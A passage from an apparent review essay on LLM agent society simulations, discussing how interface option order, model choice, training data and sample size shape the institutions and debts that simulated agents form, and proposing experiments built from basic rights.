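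Larger simulations also tend to have institutions built in. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a society that already has a labour market, supply chains and automated trading, and examines whether specialisation and differences in wealth emerge within it.

### Menus, models and separate worlds

Designers can influence how much debt agents take on by changing the order in which options are listed. Li (2026), in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, gave groups of 15 agents three choices: borrow to buy more of an asset, sell some to repay debt, or do nothing. Groups that saw borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than groups that saw repayment first, though the choices were otherwise the same. If the order had no effect, the probability of a gap this large would be 2 in 8,100.

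Li used small models, and stronger ones may pay less attention to the order. But adding a "form a company" button does much more than reorder a list. Agents can infer from the button that companies exist, that the designer thought of them and perhaps that a good player would press it. The loans in Zhang and Shang's worlds are better evidence because the agents had to build them from simpler actions. Even there, having both elections and scarce jobs strongly suggests the idea of trading jobs for votes.

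Such ideas may also come from the training data, and using several models only partly addresses this, because their makers train them on much of the same writing. Large differences between models, however, suggest that optimisation alone doesn't determine the outcome, since capable agents with the same goal and options should then behave much more alike. When Regmi and colleagues replaced one model with another, every outcome they measured changed, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work, including an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees. People with stronger models got better deals, and those with weaker ones didn't notice.

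A world with six agents also counts as only one observation, even if it has hundreds of messages and dozens of transfers, because the agents affect each other. If funds appeared in one world in ten, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 24 worlds and a 28% chance of seeing none in 12. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations have often had only two agents and a fixed way of interacting, which leaves even less room for a new organisation to appear.

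Researchers may also overlook a new form because they look only for familiar ones. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulated three ways to treat a copy of an agent's planning skill: as an independent supplier with its own account, as a licensed tool that earned money for the original owner through temporary workers, or as a successor that shared the original's duties but not its savings. The same 64 tasks got done in exactly the same way each time, but the owners, debts and payments differed. The researchers found no close human equivalent to the third arrangement.

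A better experiment would let agents combine basic rights, such as who owns an asset, who must do the work and who gets paid, without naming the result. Gurney and Morstatter argue that if a careful search like this repeatedly produced familiar institutions, it would be the first evidence that those institutions exist for reasons deeper than human limitations.
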